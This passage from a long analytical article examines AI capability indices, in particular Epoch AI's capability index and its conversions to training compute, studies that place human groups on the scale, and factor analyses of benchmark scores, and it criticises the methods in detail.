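The pooled value is probably too high for this purpose. Newer models tend to have more compute and better recipes, so fitting one line through all of them attributes to compute some of the improvement that came from the recipes. Estimating k within a family avoids this, but leaves only twelve models from one company, all from before developers began to train models to reason at length. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 has such a low slope, and trust that estimate less than the others. Adding Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, which they had left out because its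 models are distilled (trained partly on the output of larger models), changes the average only to 0.1625.

### Why a compute figure needs a date

The formula for OOM assumes that b stays the same, and in reality it rises every year. Holding k at 0.168, Ho and colleagues calculated b for each model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. Solving the capability equation for compute gives F = exp((C − b)/k), so the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls each year by a factor of

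exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

Suppose a model reached some position in 2023 with 10²⁵ FLOP. At this rate, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP would have been enough by 2025. Both figures are correct, so any statement of how much compute a position takes has to name a year and a standard of algorithms and data, as in "10²⁵ FLOP with the methods of 2023".

The same caution applies to gaps. At the trend of 0.55 units a year, the leading models take 1.8 years to climb one unit. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. That makes 19-fold growth, or 1.3 OOM, over 1.8 years. The formula gives 2.6 OOM for one unit, so only about half of that came from extra compute, and improvements in b made up the rest. Researchers often combine the two as effective compute, which is the actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency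 since a reference date. One unit is therefore about 2.6 OOM of effective compute.

### How uncertain is the yearly gain?

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Across the three Llama families, the 95% intervals together run from no improvement to a 50-fold reduction in compute each year. The slope k is the main reason, because it enters the calculation twice. A lower k means compute explains less of the observed rise in capability, so more of the rise is attributed to b. Any given rise in b also converts into a larger factor, because we divide it by k. The central estimates are about 4-fold a year with Llama 2's slope and 20-fold with Llama 3.1's.

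Other methods do no better. Ho and colleagues looked directly for models that matched an earlier capability with less compute. Depending on the capability level, the reduction ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. Such comparisons can be very misleading over short intervals. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, over a year.

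MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits similar lines to a different capability index and reaches a weighted average of about 60-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review by Anson Ho, gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This is above the sixfold figure partly because the review includes an estimate of what reasoning training adds. Such a wide interval makes it risky to convert a compute figure from one year to another, since a two-year adjustment could be anything from a factor of 4 to 2,500.

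### What goes into b

Better data may account for most of the rise in b, which is commonly called algorithmic progress. Epoch AI points to filtered and synthetic training text, and to distillation. An early example of distillation is DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT, which kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. This counts as a large gain in efficiency only because the usual calculation leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

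Some innovations also change k. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of neural network. To reach the same accuracy, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times, although the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸. On this account, much of the measured progress up to 2023 came from using ever more compute on two innovations, the transformer and a better balance between model size and amount of training text.

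The lines for different years may therefore not be parallel. If newer recipes have a steeper slope, gaining a unit of capability takes fewer orders of magnitude of compute than with older ones, and switching to them cuts the compute needed by a larger factor at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but had too few models at widely different scales to test it. A compute figure is therefore most reliable near the scale and recipes used to estimate k.

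### Item response scaling laws

The studies of public models are limited by pieced-together compute estimates and by many uncontrolled differences between the models. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) instead used a controlled set of 6,612 checkpoints, or snapshots saved during training, from models of 14 sizes and 25 mixtures of training data. All the checkpoints answered 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks.

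The method puts item response theory inside the scaling law. Each model's capability is a straight line in log compute, C = k ln F + b, with constants fitted separately for each data mixture. The predicted benchmark score is then the average over its questions:

score = (1/N) Σ σ(αⱼ(C − Dⱼ))

Every question j has its own difficulty and slope, so the law no longer has to treat a benchmark as one large item. Truong and colleagues also replaced right-or-wrong answers with the probability an AI model assigns to the correct option. In simulations with the one-parameter model, this let them recover the difficulties from as few as two test takers, compared with 64 or more using right-or-wrong answers. People taking a test don't supply these probabilities, so a study of people still needs many participants.

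To test the method, they estimated question difficulties from five of the data mixtures. They then measured models trained on the other 20 mixtures with only 50 questions per benchmark, and used small models to predict which mixture would be best for models with one billion parameters. The new method matched the best conventional one on three benchmarks and beat it on four. On the other three, including WinoGrande, it produced no usable trend, because nearly all the questions were about equally hard and did little to distinguish the models. Capabilities estimated from an easy set of science questions also predicted scores on a harder set, even though the method had not used those models' results on the harder set.

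This is better evidence for a straight line in log compute than the public models provide, because the recipes and the compute are known. However, the models are small, with at most one billion parameters. Each data mixture also has its own k and b, which confirms that no single conversion between capability and compute applies to all models, even when they differ only in their training text.

### Reinforcement learning and compute at answer time

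All the values of k above come from models that got nearly all their training from pre-training, which means predicting the next token of text. Since late 2024, developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The resulting reasoning models also use much more compute when they answer. Because of both changes, position on the axis no longer has a simple relationship to training compute.

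Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much extra pre-training would have matched the gains from reasoning models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, OpenAI's o1 did as well as GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, would have with about nine times more pre-training. The actual increase in training compute was probably below 20%. Across several models and three benchmarks, the central estimate is about tenfold, with individual estimates ranging from 1-fold to 100-fold. The index gives a similar estimate. GPT-4o's capability is 1.77 and o1's is 2.28, and at k = 0.168 that gap of 0.51 units equals a 21-fold increase in compute.

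In Anthropic's models, about half of the gain came from training and half from longer thinking at answer time. The same trained model can therefore have several positions on the axis, depending on how long its users let it think. The gain also varies by subject. Reasoning models did much better on competition mathematics, but hardly better at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. So a tenfold equivalent is an average over a particular set of benchmarks, and a different set would give a different number.

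The conversion clearly fails for GPT-5. It is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5, so with b unchanged it should have needed 28 times more compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's because OpenAI concentrated on reinforcement learning and other post-training of a smaller model. In the formula, this means b rose by at least 0.56 in about half a year, nearly four times the usual pace.

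Researchers are now fitting separate laws for reinforcement learning. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines one in which performance R starts at R₀ and rises towards a ceiling A as reinforcement-learning compute F grows:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (F_mid/F)^B)

This is the same S-curve, with log compute in place of capability, ln F_mid in place of difficulty, and B in place of the slope, because (F_mid/F)^B equals exp(−B(ln F − ln F_mid)). The logarithmic relation therefore has the same form, except that the ceiling may be below 100%. If it is, more reinforcement learning of the same model eventually stops raising its position, and a straight line in log compute will overestimate the gain.

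Both this curve and a simple line in log compute fitted the observed training runs with an average R² above 0.99. In mathematics, they also reliably predicted performance at up to twice the compute, but their predictions for coding and planning were more erratic. Doubling compute is only 0.3 OOM, far less than the several OOM that people want to convert.

The benefit also depends on the model being trained. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), which covers models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models learned more efficiently, but the advantage levelled off. At equal compute, the 32-billion model initially outperformed the 72-billion one because it could complete more training steps. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size follows a power law in the available compute. These regularities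 help developers plan runs, but they mean that we can no longer predict capability from total FLOP alone. We would also need to know how the developer divided it between pre-training and reinforcement learning.

Compute used at answer time is hard to convert for another reason. Its effect doesn't match any single shift along the axis. Truong and colleagues extended their method to repeated attempts, where a model succeeds if any one of n independent answers is correct. A model with chance p of success on one attempt has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ over n attempts. Ten attempts raise a 1% chance to 10% and a 50% chance to 99.9%. On questions with a slope of 1, these gains are equivalent to 2.3 and 6.9 extra units of capability, respectively. It is therefore better to leave C unchanged and state the number of attempts separately. Their evidence for this extension is preliminary, with 12 models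 and 120 questions.

For the newest models, the conversion is best read as a hypothetical estimate of the compute an older recipe would need to reach the same score. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174, which is 24 points above GPT-5. At k = 0.168, that gap is 2.6 orders of magnitude, so closing it with GPT-5's recipe would take about 400 times more compute. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would have increased by a factor of about 7 in the 15 months between the two releases. The rest of the gain would have to come from better methods, better data and more thinking at answer time. Epoch AI notes that outsiders can't separate these contributions because developers publish too little about their compute after pre-training.

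## What happens when groups of people are entered as if they were models?

The formula behind the index doesn't require test takers to be AI models. If a group of people has scores on some of the same benchmarks, we can estimate a capability C for the group too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* acknowledged that the index had no human baseline when it launched. In 2026 a research group, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, set out to supply one in *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* by adding groups of people to the data of Ho and colleagues as if each group were another model.

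On the lab's main scale, the groups rank in the order most people would expect, from crowd workers at the bottom to elite performers at the top. The lab had to remove eight of the 38 benchmarks to get that order. With all 38 included, average people ranked above experts.

### Two ways to place a group

The quicker way needs only one benchmark whose difficulty D and slope α we know. We put the group's score into the inverted curve from the first section, C = D + logit(score)/α. Crowd workers solved 77% of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI, which has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21 in ECI points. The logit of 0.77 is 1.21, so C = 145.4 + 1.21/0.21 = 151. By this calculation, an average crowd worker is slightly more capable than GPT-5, which has a capability of 150.

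The table repeats the calculation for other groups in the lab's data. The curves for FrontierMath and GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, are rough estimates from the model scores that Epoch AI lists beside ECI values. FrontierMath has a difficulty of about 157 and a slope of about 0.16, and GSM8K has a difficulty of about 110 and a slope of about 0.15.

| Group | Benchmark | Score | Position from this benchmark alone (ECI points) |
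|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | ARC-AGI | 77% | 151 |
| Science and engineering graduates | ARC-AGI | 98% | 164 |
| Annotators with a bachelor's degree | GSM8K | 96.8% | 133 |
| Teams of mathematicians | FrontierMath | 35% | 153 |
| PhDs from other fields | GPQA Diamond | 21.9% | none |

The PhDs from other fields have no position because they scored 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice test where guessing would earn 25%. Epoch AI's correction for guessing makes their score negative, and a negative score has no logit. The graduates and the annotators are both educated people working outside a specialty, but their positions are 31 points apart, which is more than two years of AI progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

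The lab chose the other way, which is to add the group to the data and fit all its scores jointly by least squares, as for the models. A joint fit returns a number even when the benchmarks disagree as badly as those in the table, because it finds the compromise with the smallest total error. The human scores also affect the estimates of D and α. This effect is small on a benchmark with many model scores but can be large on one with few.

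### Five groups and thirteen scores

The lab sorted published human scores into four tiers. It also formed committees, whose scores come from a majority vote or a team's combined work. The table lists the five groups in the main analysis, the scores used for each, and its fitted capability.

| Group | Who belongs to it | Scores | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Human | Crowd workers and other non-specialists | ScienceQA 88.4%, MMLU 34.5% | 0.55 |
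| Skilled Generalist | People with advanced education in another field | GSM8K 96.8%, OSWorld 72.4%, MATH 40%, GPQA Diamond 21.9% | 1.54 |
| Domain Expert | Specialists at PhD level, or expert professionals | MMLU 89.8%, GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7% | 2.54 |
| Committee of Domain Experts | Several experts together | PRBench Finance 79.6%, FrontierMath 35% | 2.97 |
| Top Performer | Elite individuals | GeoBench 90%, MATH 90% | 4.53 |

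(ScienceQA consists of school science questions, OSWorld of tasks on a computer desktop, MATH of competition problems, PRBench Finance of realistic finance tasks and GeoBench of photographs to locate on a map. The lab also lists a TriviaQA score of 79.7% for the Average Human, although TriviaQA is one of the benchmarks it removed.)

The human groups therefore have thirteen scores in total, compared with 1,324 for the models in the original data. Ho and colleagues required each model to have scores on at least four benchmarks, and only the Skilled Generalist group would have met that requirement.

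Some of the thirteen scores each come from a single person. The 40% on MATH is the score of one computer science PhD student, and the 90% is the score of one three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab entered both under MATH Level 5, the hardest of the benchmark's five difficulty levels, but the source list in its appendix shows that the two people answered questions from all levels. They would presumably have scored lower on the hardest questions alone, so the lab probably placed both groups too high.

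Other scores don't measure the same thing as a model's score. The PRBench Finance figure is the rate at which human experts agreed with one another. The 35% on FrontierMath counts every problem that at least one team solved, so no single team did that well. Those teams comprised 40 strong mathematics undergraduates and specialists, who worked for four and a half hours with internet access. The MMLU score for Domain Experts is an estimate by the benchmark's authors.

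The lab acknowledges these weaknesses. It cites Wei and colleagues, who argued at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025 that existing human baselines are not rigorous or well documented enough to support reliable comparisons between people and AI. Their paper includes a checklist for collecting and reporting better baselines. Poor documentation is a particular problem for the lab's method because someone has to assign each score to a tier based on a line or two of description.

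### Where the groups stand and when models passed them

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab posted its results on 9 March 2026. The Skilled Generalist was just below Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from early 2024, and the Domain Expert was level with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Committees of experts and Top Performers were both above GPT-5, the strongest model in the data at 2.81.

To date the crossings, the lab fitted a straight line through the top three models at each point in time:

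| Group | Date at which the trend line reaches it |
|---|---|
| Average Human | December 2022 |
| Skilled Generalist | February 2024 |
| Domain Expert | May 2025 |
| Top Performer | October 2027 (forecast) |

The line rises by about 0.82 units a year. The steps from Average Human to Domain Expert and from Domain Expert to Top Performer are both 1.99 units, so each takes 29 months. The first date, December 2022, may be less reliable. Ho and colleagues restrict their main analysis to models from 2023 onwards because earlier data are sparse. If the lab did the same, that date comes from extending the line back to before the first model in the data.

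The forecast for Top Performers has a 95% confidence interval from May 2027 to March 2028. This interval includes uncertainty about the models' trend but not about the Top Performers' own position, which is probably larger. If both of their scores came from benchmarks with a slope of 1, true scores of 85% instead of 90% would lower their capability by 0.46 units, and true scores of 95% would raise it by 0.75 units. At 0.82 units a year, those two cases are about a year and a half apart, while the published interval is ten months wide.

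The lab draws error bars around the human groups and describes them as 95% confidence intervals. However, it calculates them with Ho and colleagues' 5% loss rule, which has no stated probability, so the bars can't fill the gap in the forecast.

The Average Human's scores on ScienceQA and MMLU imply very different capabilities. After removing WinoGrande, the lab used ScienceQA to define the zero of the scale. If it fixed ScienceQA as Ho and colleagues fixed WinoGrande, with D = 0 and α = 1, a score of 88.4% on its own implies a capability of 2.03, halfway between the Skilled Generalist and the Domain Expert. The low MMLU score pulls the joint estimate down to 0.55, which predicts only 63% on ScienceQA, 25 percentage points below the real score. A third test score could have changed this group's estimate substantially.

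One reader objected that models can't have passed average humans, generalists and experts in any ordinary sense, because all three still have jobs. The reader thought the tier names obscured a more modest finding, that AI can do increasingly complex tasks. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab agreed that a model at the Domain Expert level can't necessarily replace an expert, since real work involves ambiguity, social context and lengthy revision that benchmarks leave out. But it pointed out that real experts took these tests, under time limits, and did worse than the leading models. This reply defends the comparison on GPQA Diamond well, but is weaker for tiers that contain an agreement rate and an estimate.

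### With every benchmark included, average people outrank experts

When the lab fitted all 38 benchmarks, the Average Human ranked above both the Skilled Generalist and the Domain Expert. Two features of the data together caused this ranking.

The fit estimates a benchmark's difficulty (D) almost entirely from AI models' scores. If models do badly on a benchmark, it gets a high D, and anyone who does well on it gets a high capability score (C). But some benchmarks are hard for models and easy for nearly everyone else (see the next section). Average people scored 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions, and three volunteers got every question right on VPCT, a test of predicting where a ball will roll. The formula treats these results as successes on very difficult tests.

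Researchers also gave different tests to different groups. They mostly tested average people on common sense and experts on advanced science, because showing that people can do common-sense tasks, such as following a rolling ball, doesn't require experts. Average people therefore had high scores on tests that looked hard, and no scores on GPQA Diamond or FrontierMath. The Skilled Generalist had the opposite problem, with a score below chance on GPQA Diamond.

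Neither feature alone would have caused this. If every group had taken every test, experts would presumably have matched average people on the puzzles and beaten them on the science, so the groups would have been in the right order, even if all of them were placed too high relative to the models. If people and models had found the same things hard, scores from different tests would still have been comparable, which is the purpose of the method.

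The lab tried to show that missing data were the main cause by adding made-up scores. Wherever average people had scored above 90% on a benchmark, such as WinoGrande or VPCT, it assigned 100% to generalists and experts. These filler scores are plausible guesses, and the lab says their exact values don't matter. Most of the expert groups moved back above the Average Human, but the Average Human remained higher than the lab thought reasonable. The lab attributed the remaining error to the lack of average people's scores on hard benchmarks, and expects more data of the right kind to fix it.

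The experiment supports the first part of this explanation. But it corrected the order by raising the experts, since the added scores were all perfect and none belonged to average people. Compared with the models, the experts moved further from their original position, and the average people's scores were as misleading as before.

Collecting average people's scores on the hardest benchmarks might help less than the lab hopes. The crowd workers' ARC-AGI score alone puts them at 151 points. If they also scored 0% on FrontierMath, the best joint estimate, using the rough curves above, would fall only to about 148.5, where the formula predicts 66% on ARC-AGI and 20% on FrontierMath. Ten separate zeros on benchmarks like FrontierMath would still leave them at about 144, roughly level with o3. A zero lowers the estimate so little because a model at 144 also does poorly on such tests, which makes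 a zero only slightly worse than expected. Tests of medium difficulty, which strong models pass easily and most people don't, would lower the estimate much faster. MMLU is such a test, and it was the only one average people had taken.

### Does removing eight benchmarks assume the answer?

For its main analysis, the lab removed ARC-AGI, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SimpleBench, TriviaQA, VPCT and WinoGrande, along with all the models' scores on them. It kept mainly technical and scientific benchmarks, where it judged the order of difficulty to be reasonably similar for people and AI.

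The single-axis model requires people and AI to agree about what is difficult, and the lab selected benchmarks for that agreement, which to some extent assumes the answer. The fit to the remaining benchmarks therefore can't be evidence that people and models share an axis. It also isn't much evidence that the order from Average Human to Top Performer came from the data, because the lab took the wrong order as the sign that the first fit had failed.

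The lab argues that the removed benchmarks never met the method's assumptions. HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a description, and ARC-AGI were designed to be trivial for people and difficult for machines, so a formula that assigns each benchmark a single difficulty can't fit both groups. The software supported only one axis at the time. The lab also limited its headline claim to technical and scientific skills and published the failed fit in an appendix.

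That is a fair defense of a narrower claim, but the two sets of benchmarks are not clearly distinct. Average people scored 92% on OpenBookQA and 88% on ScienceQA, which both contain school science questions, yet the lab removed the first and made the second the anchor of the new scale. The lab also kept OSWorld, although students who had never used the software completed 72% of its tasks. The result would have been more convincing if the lab had written down a rule for which benchmarks to keep before the first fit, and applied it without looking at where the human groups landed.

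The filter does less damage to comparisons between experts and models than to the distances between tiers. Specialists scored 81% on GPQA Diamond in one study and 70% in another, and anyone can compare a model's score with those figures without a common scale. But the Average Human and the Skilled Generalist share no benchmark in the main analysis, so the 0.99-unit gap between them relies entirely on the assumption that the filter was meant to protect.

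### Linking the tiers to the original scale and to ECI points

The lab's capability scores use different units from those of Ho and colleagues because the lab changed the anchor and the set of benchmarks. GPT-5 scores 2.81 on the lab's scale and 2.65 on the original, while Claude 3 Opus scores just above 1.54 on the lab's scale and 1.67 on the original. The gap between the two models is therefore about 1.26 units on the lab's scale, roughly 1.3 times the gap of 0.98 on the original.

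With two shared models we can estimate the straight line that links the scales. Taking Claude 3 Opus to be at 1.55 on the lab's scale gives

C(original) = 0.78 × C(lab) + 0.46

A similar line leads to ECI points. In Epoch AI's table GPT-5 is at 150 and Claude 3 Opus at 126.7, so

ECI = 150 + 18.5 × (C(lab) − 2.81)

Neither Epoch AI nor the lab has published these conversions, and the results below are rough arithmetic.

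| Group | Lab's scale | Original scale | ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Human | 0.55 | 0.9 | 108 |
| Skilled Generalist | 1.54 | 1.7 | 127 |
| Domain Expert | 2.54 | 2.4 | 145 |
| Committee of Domain Experts | 2.97 | 2.8 | 153 |
| Top Performer | 4.53 | 4.0 | 182 |

Two checks suggest how large the error is. The line puts Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not used to find it, at 145.0, close to the 146.2 in Epoch AI's table. The fit is worse at the lower end. ScienceQA had a difficulty of 0.776 on the original scale, but the line puts it at 0.46 if it is the zero of the lab's scale. The difference equals about 7 ECI points, so the Average Human's position could easily be wrong by that much. The Top Performer is far above both linking models, so its converted value depends on the line staying straight over a range where it has not been checked.

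On this conversion, Claude Fable 5.2, with 174 ECI points, would be at about 4.1 on the lab's scale, and GPT-6 Astra, with 169, at about 3.8. Today's best models would be well above the Committee of Domain Experts and a little below the Top Performer. At 14 points a year, models would gain the remaining 8 points about seven months after Fable 5.2's release in November 2026. They would therefore match the Top Performer in the middle of 2027, near the early end of the lab's interval.

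Changes in the index add further uncertainty. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 142.5 points in the older table used for the conversion, but 148 on Epoch AI's later comparison page, *Claude Opus 4.5*. Part of the difference may come from better test settings. But 5.5 points is most of the distance between Fable 5.2 and the Top Performer, so we can't tell from these numbers whether models have already passed that tier.

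The gap can be wider on individual benchmarks than the tiers suggest. The same Epoch AI page lists a best score of 100% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a benchmark on which all the human teams together solved 35%. When the lab wrote in March that elite individual performance was still out of reach, it named FrontierMath as one of its two examples of a very hard benchmark.

### Four axes and an order fixed in advance

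The lab had announced a version with several axes, and published it around the end of August 2026 as *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026). Every test taker now has four capabilities, and every benchmark has four slopes, which determine how much each capability counts:

score = g + (1 − g) σ(α₁C₁ + α₂C₂ + α₃C₃ + α₄C₄ − D)

Here g is again the guess rate. The lab named each axis after the benchmarks that depend most purely on it: Fluid Intelligence (abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI), Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning, Agentic Capabilities (long tasks such as software projects) and Legacy QA (older question-answering tests). The eight removed benchmarks could be restored because average people can now be strong on one axis and weak on another.

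The human data grew to 52 scores for nine tiers, including two tiers of high-school students, and some scores changed tier. The Olympiad medalist's score moved from Top Performer in March to Domain Expert. The MMLU estimate, which comes from the 95th percentile of student results, moved from Domain Expert to High School Top Performer. The Top Performer tier therefore covers different people in the March and August forecasts.

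Even with more scores, researchers had results for only 6% of the possible pairs of test taker and benchmark, and without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit produced different sets of axes. The lab added two assumptions. The first favored each new model in a series being better than its predecessor, though the data could override this. The second fixed an order for people, in which a Domain Expert must be at least as good as a Skilled Generalist on every axis, and a committee at least as good as its members.

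This order is a reasonable description of people, but it prevents the new fit from repeating the old one's failure, whatever the scores are. The data determine only how far apart the tiers are. With both assumptions, the four-axis model predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis fitted to all the benchmarks, improving total log probability density by about 1,000 (standard error 33). Most of that improvement came from the extra axes, since the two assumptions together added only about 107.

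The results differ sharply by axis, as of late August 2026:

| Axis | Leading models compared with people | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | Above every human tier, with probabilities of 0.85 to 0.95 | Already passed |
| Agentic Capabilities | About level with the Skilled Generalist | Committee of Domain Experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid Intelligence | Probably above the Average Human, below experts | Domain Expert by spring 2027, Top Performer by mid-2028 |

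People are also ahead on the Legacy QA axis, but the lab makes no forecast for it because nobody has tested recent models on the benchmarks that best define it.

The two studies give very different dates for when models overtook people in science. In the March study, the trend line reached Domain Experts in May 2025. In the August study, every model on the science axis since 2023 was already above all the human tiers. Much of the difference comes from the tests that define the new axis. Two of them are the chemistry and biology parts of WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Specialists with PhDs scored only 43% in chemistry and 61% in biology, while the best models scored 81% and 88%. The lab concludes that the axis measures breadth of recall more than the ability to do science.

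The forecasts for the other two axes rest on very little human data. In the lab's list of baselines, no Domain Expert has a score on ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT, the three benchmarks that define Fluid Intelligence. The experts' position on that axis must therefore come from the imposed order and from what can be inferred from their other scores. None of the benchmarks named as defining the agentic axis (GBAEval, the Remote Labor Index and SWE-Bench Pro) has a human score from any tier.

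As a result, the human tiers' positions vary when the lab repeats the fit. Six of ten runs gave the positions in the table, while the other four gave different positions that described the scores equally well. In those four, the human tiers were on average 2.71 units lower on the agentic axis, so models were about to pass all of them. On Fluid Intelligence, the tiers were 0.71 units higher, and the best models were still below the Average Human.

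## Is there one axis, and is it the same for people as for models?

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab moved from one axis to four because different benchmarks were hard for people and for AI models. That difference leaves open whether AI models vary mainly along one axis and, if so, whether people lie on the same axis. The two questions need separate evidence, because a score derived only from models' results could rank every model correctly and still put people in the wrong place.

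### How many numbers does it take to describe a model?

Psychologists approach this kind of question with factor analysis, which looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, behind many correlated test scores. The analyst first rescales each benchmark's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With a single factor, the formula is then

score on benchmark b = λ_b × f + e_b

Here f is a model's position on the factor, the loading λ_b is how strongly benchmark b depends on the factor, and e_b is everything specific to that benchmark, including measurement error. If f is all that two benchmarks have in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. A benchmark's squared loading is the share of its variance that the factor accounts for. The principal component analysis of Ruan and colleagues is similar but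 has no separate term for error.

Ryan Burnell and three colleagues were the first to apply factor analysis to language models, in 2023, according to a review by Kearns. They tested 29 models on 34 tasks and found three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modeling. Together, the factors accounted for 82% of the variance. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modeling at 0.43. The study had more tasks than models, and the three-factor model fitted poorly by the usual standards of social science. Burnell and colleagues attributed the poor fit to the small sample.

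David Ilić reached a different answer the same year, finding one general factor that accounted for 85% of the variance. In 2024 Ilić and Gilles Gignac took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Their general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6% of the variance. They also found a smaller factor that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

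Kearns's own data come from the same leaderboard and cover 19 sets of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of varied reasoning tasks. The highest rank correlation between two sets was 0.93, for a pair that both involve looking up the attributes of listed objects. The lowest was 0.11, between a test of sports knowledge and a logic puzzle about liars.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers more recent models. In it, Greg Burnham applied principal component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table compares the results.

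| Study | Data | Largest dimension | Other dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 models, 34 tasks | Comprehension, 33% of shared variance | Reasoning, language modeling |
| Ilić, 2023 | Public leaderboards | General factor, 85% | None |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 models | General factor, 65.6% | One smaller factor |
| Kearns, simplest version | 19 sets of puzzles | One factor, 72% of shared variance | One at 16%, others small |
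| Burnham, 2025 | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | First component, about half | One of borderline significance |

(Shared variance is the part that all the factors in a model jointly account for, so those percentages run higher than shares of the total.)

All five studies found that models which do well on one test tend to do well on others. Their estimates of how much of the variation a single number captures differ, partly because the studies included different models. Suppose a benchmark score is the sum of general capability and a part specific to the benchmark, and the specific part has a variance of 1. In a sample ranging from tiny to huge models, general capability might have a variance of 4 and account for 80% of the total variance. In a sample of similar models, its variance might be 1, and its share would fall to 50%. The share falls even though the models work the same way in both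 samples, so Burnham's lower figure is poor evidence that models have become more specialized.

The ADeLe Team, which includes one of Burnell's co-authors and promotes a rival method based on rated task demands, makes the more basic objection that factor analysis detects only abilities that vary within the sample. If every model in a generation has an ability, or every model lacks it, it explains none of the differences in scores, so no factor appears for it. The structure of human abilities stays much the same over decades, while the population of AI models changes every few months. The team also considers the benchmarks too narrow, and thinks it inconsistent to credit models with one to three abilities while calling their performance jagged, meaning excellent at some tasks and poor at similar ones.

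That last argument conflates differences between models with unevenness within each model. A factor study counts the main ways models differ from each other, so it could miss strengths and weaknesses they all share. But the point about abilities that don't vary is sound, and it matters a lot once people are added to the scale.

### Claudiness

Burnham's second component gets its joke name from the models at either end of it. The five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and several versions of GPT-4o. The component gives positive weight to tests of agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task with software tools, and negative weight to tests of video understanding, predicting where a ball will roll, and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A high value therefore means a model is better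 at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and mathematics, than its general capability would suggest.

Burnham checked whether the component was more than noise by comparing it with components from random data of the same shape. Only the first component was clearly larger than its random counterpart, and Claudiness was borderline. The analysis needed a complete table of scores, so Burnham filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. This probably makes similar models look more alike than they are.

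Ho and colleagues found much the same specialization by comparing each model's actual scores with those predicted from its single capability number. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, the prediction was too high for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, where models must locate photographs on a map, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. The single number still predicted scores well on most benchmarks with plenty of data, and R² averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40.

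Epoch AI publishes separate scores by domain. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty D and slope α from the general fit, then re-estimates a model's capability using only its scores in that domain, provided there are at least two. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, compared with 166 in general. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general score, 164, but a higher software score, 167. Claude models have scored higher in software than in general across most generations, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). Their weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had mathematics scores within a point of their general scores.

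A six-point gap between two domains is noticeable. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.16, roughly that of FrontierMath, six points would raise an expected score from 50% to 72%. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, they represent about five months of progress. The gap is still small compared with the 40 points between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, so a single number is useful for comparing models released years apart but not for choosing among the best current models.

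We can't use domain scores to tell whether models improve faster in mathematics than in software, because Epoch AI rescales every domain so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. This makes all domains rise at the same overall pace. It also makes each of those two models look equally capable in every domain, although Burnham's analysis put one among the five most Claude-like models and the other among the five least. If the two were 24 points apart in mathematics beforehand, the rescaling would shrink that gap to 20, and a model 6 points above GPT-5 would end up 5 points above it.

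### Do models share an ability or only a history?

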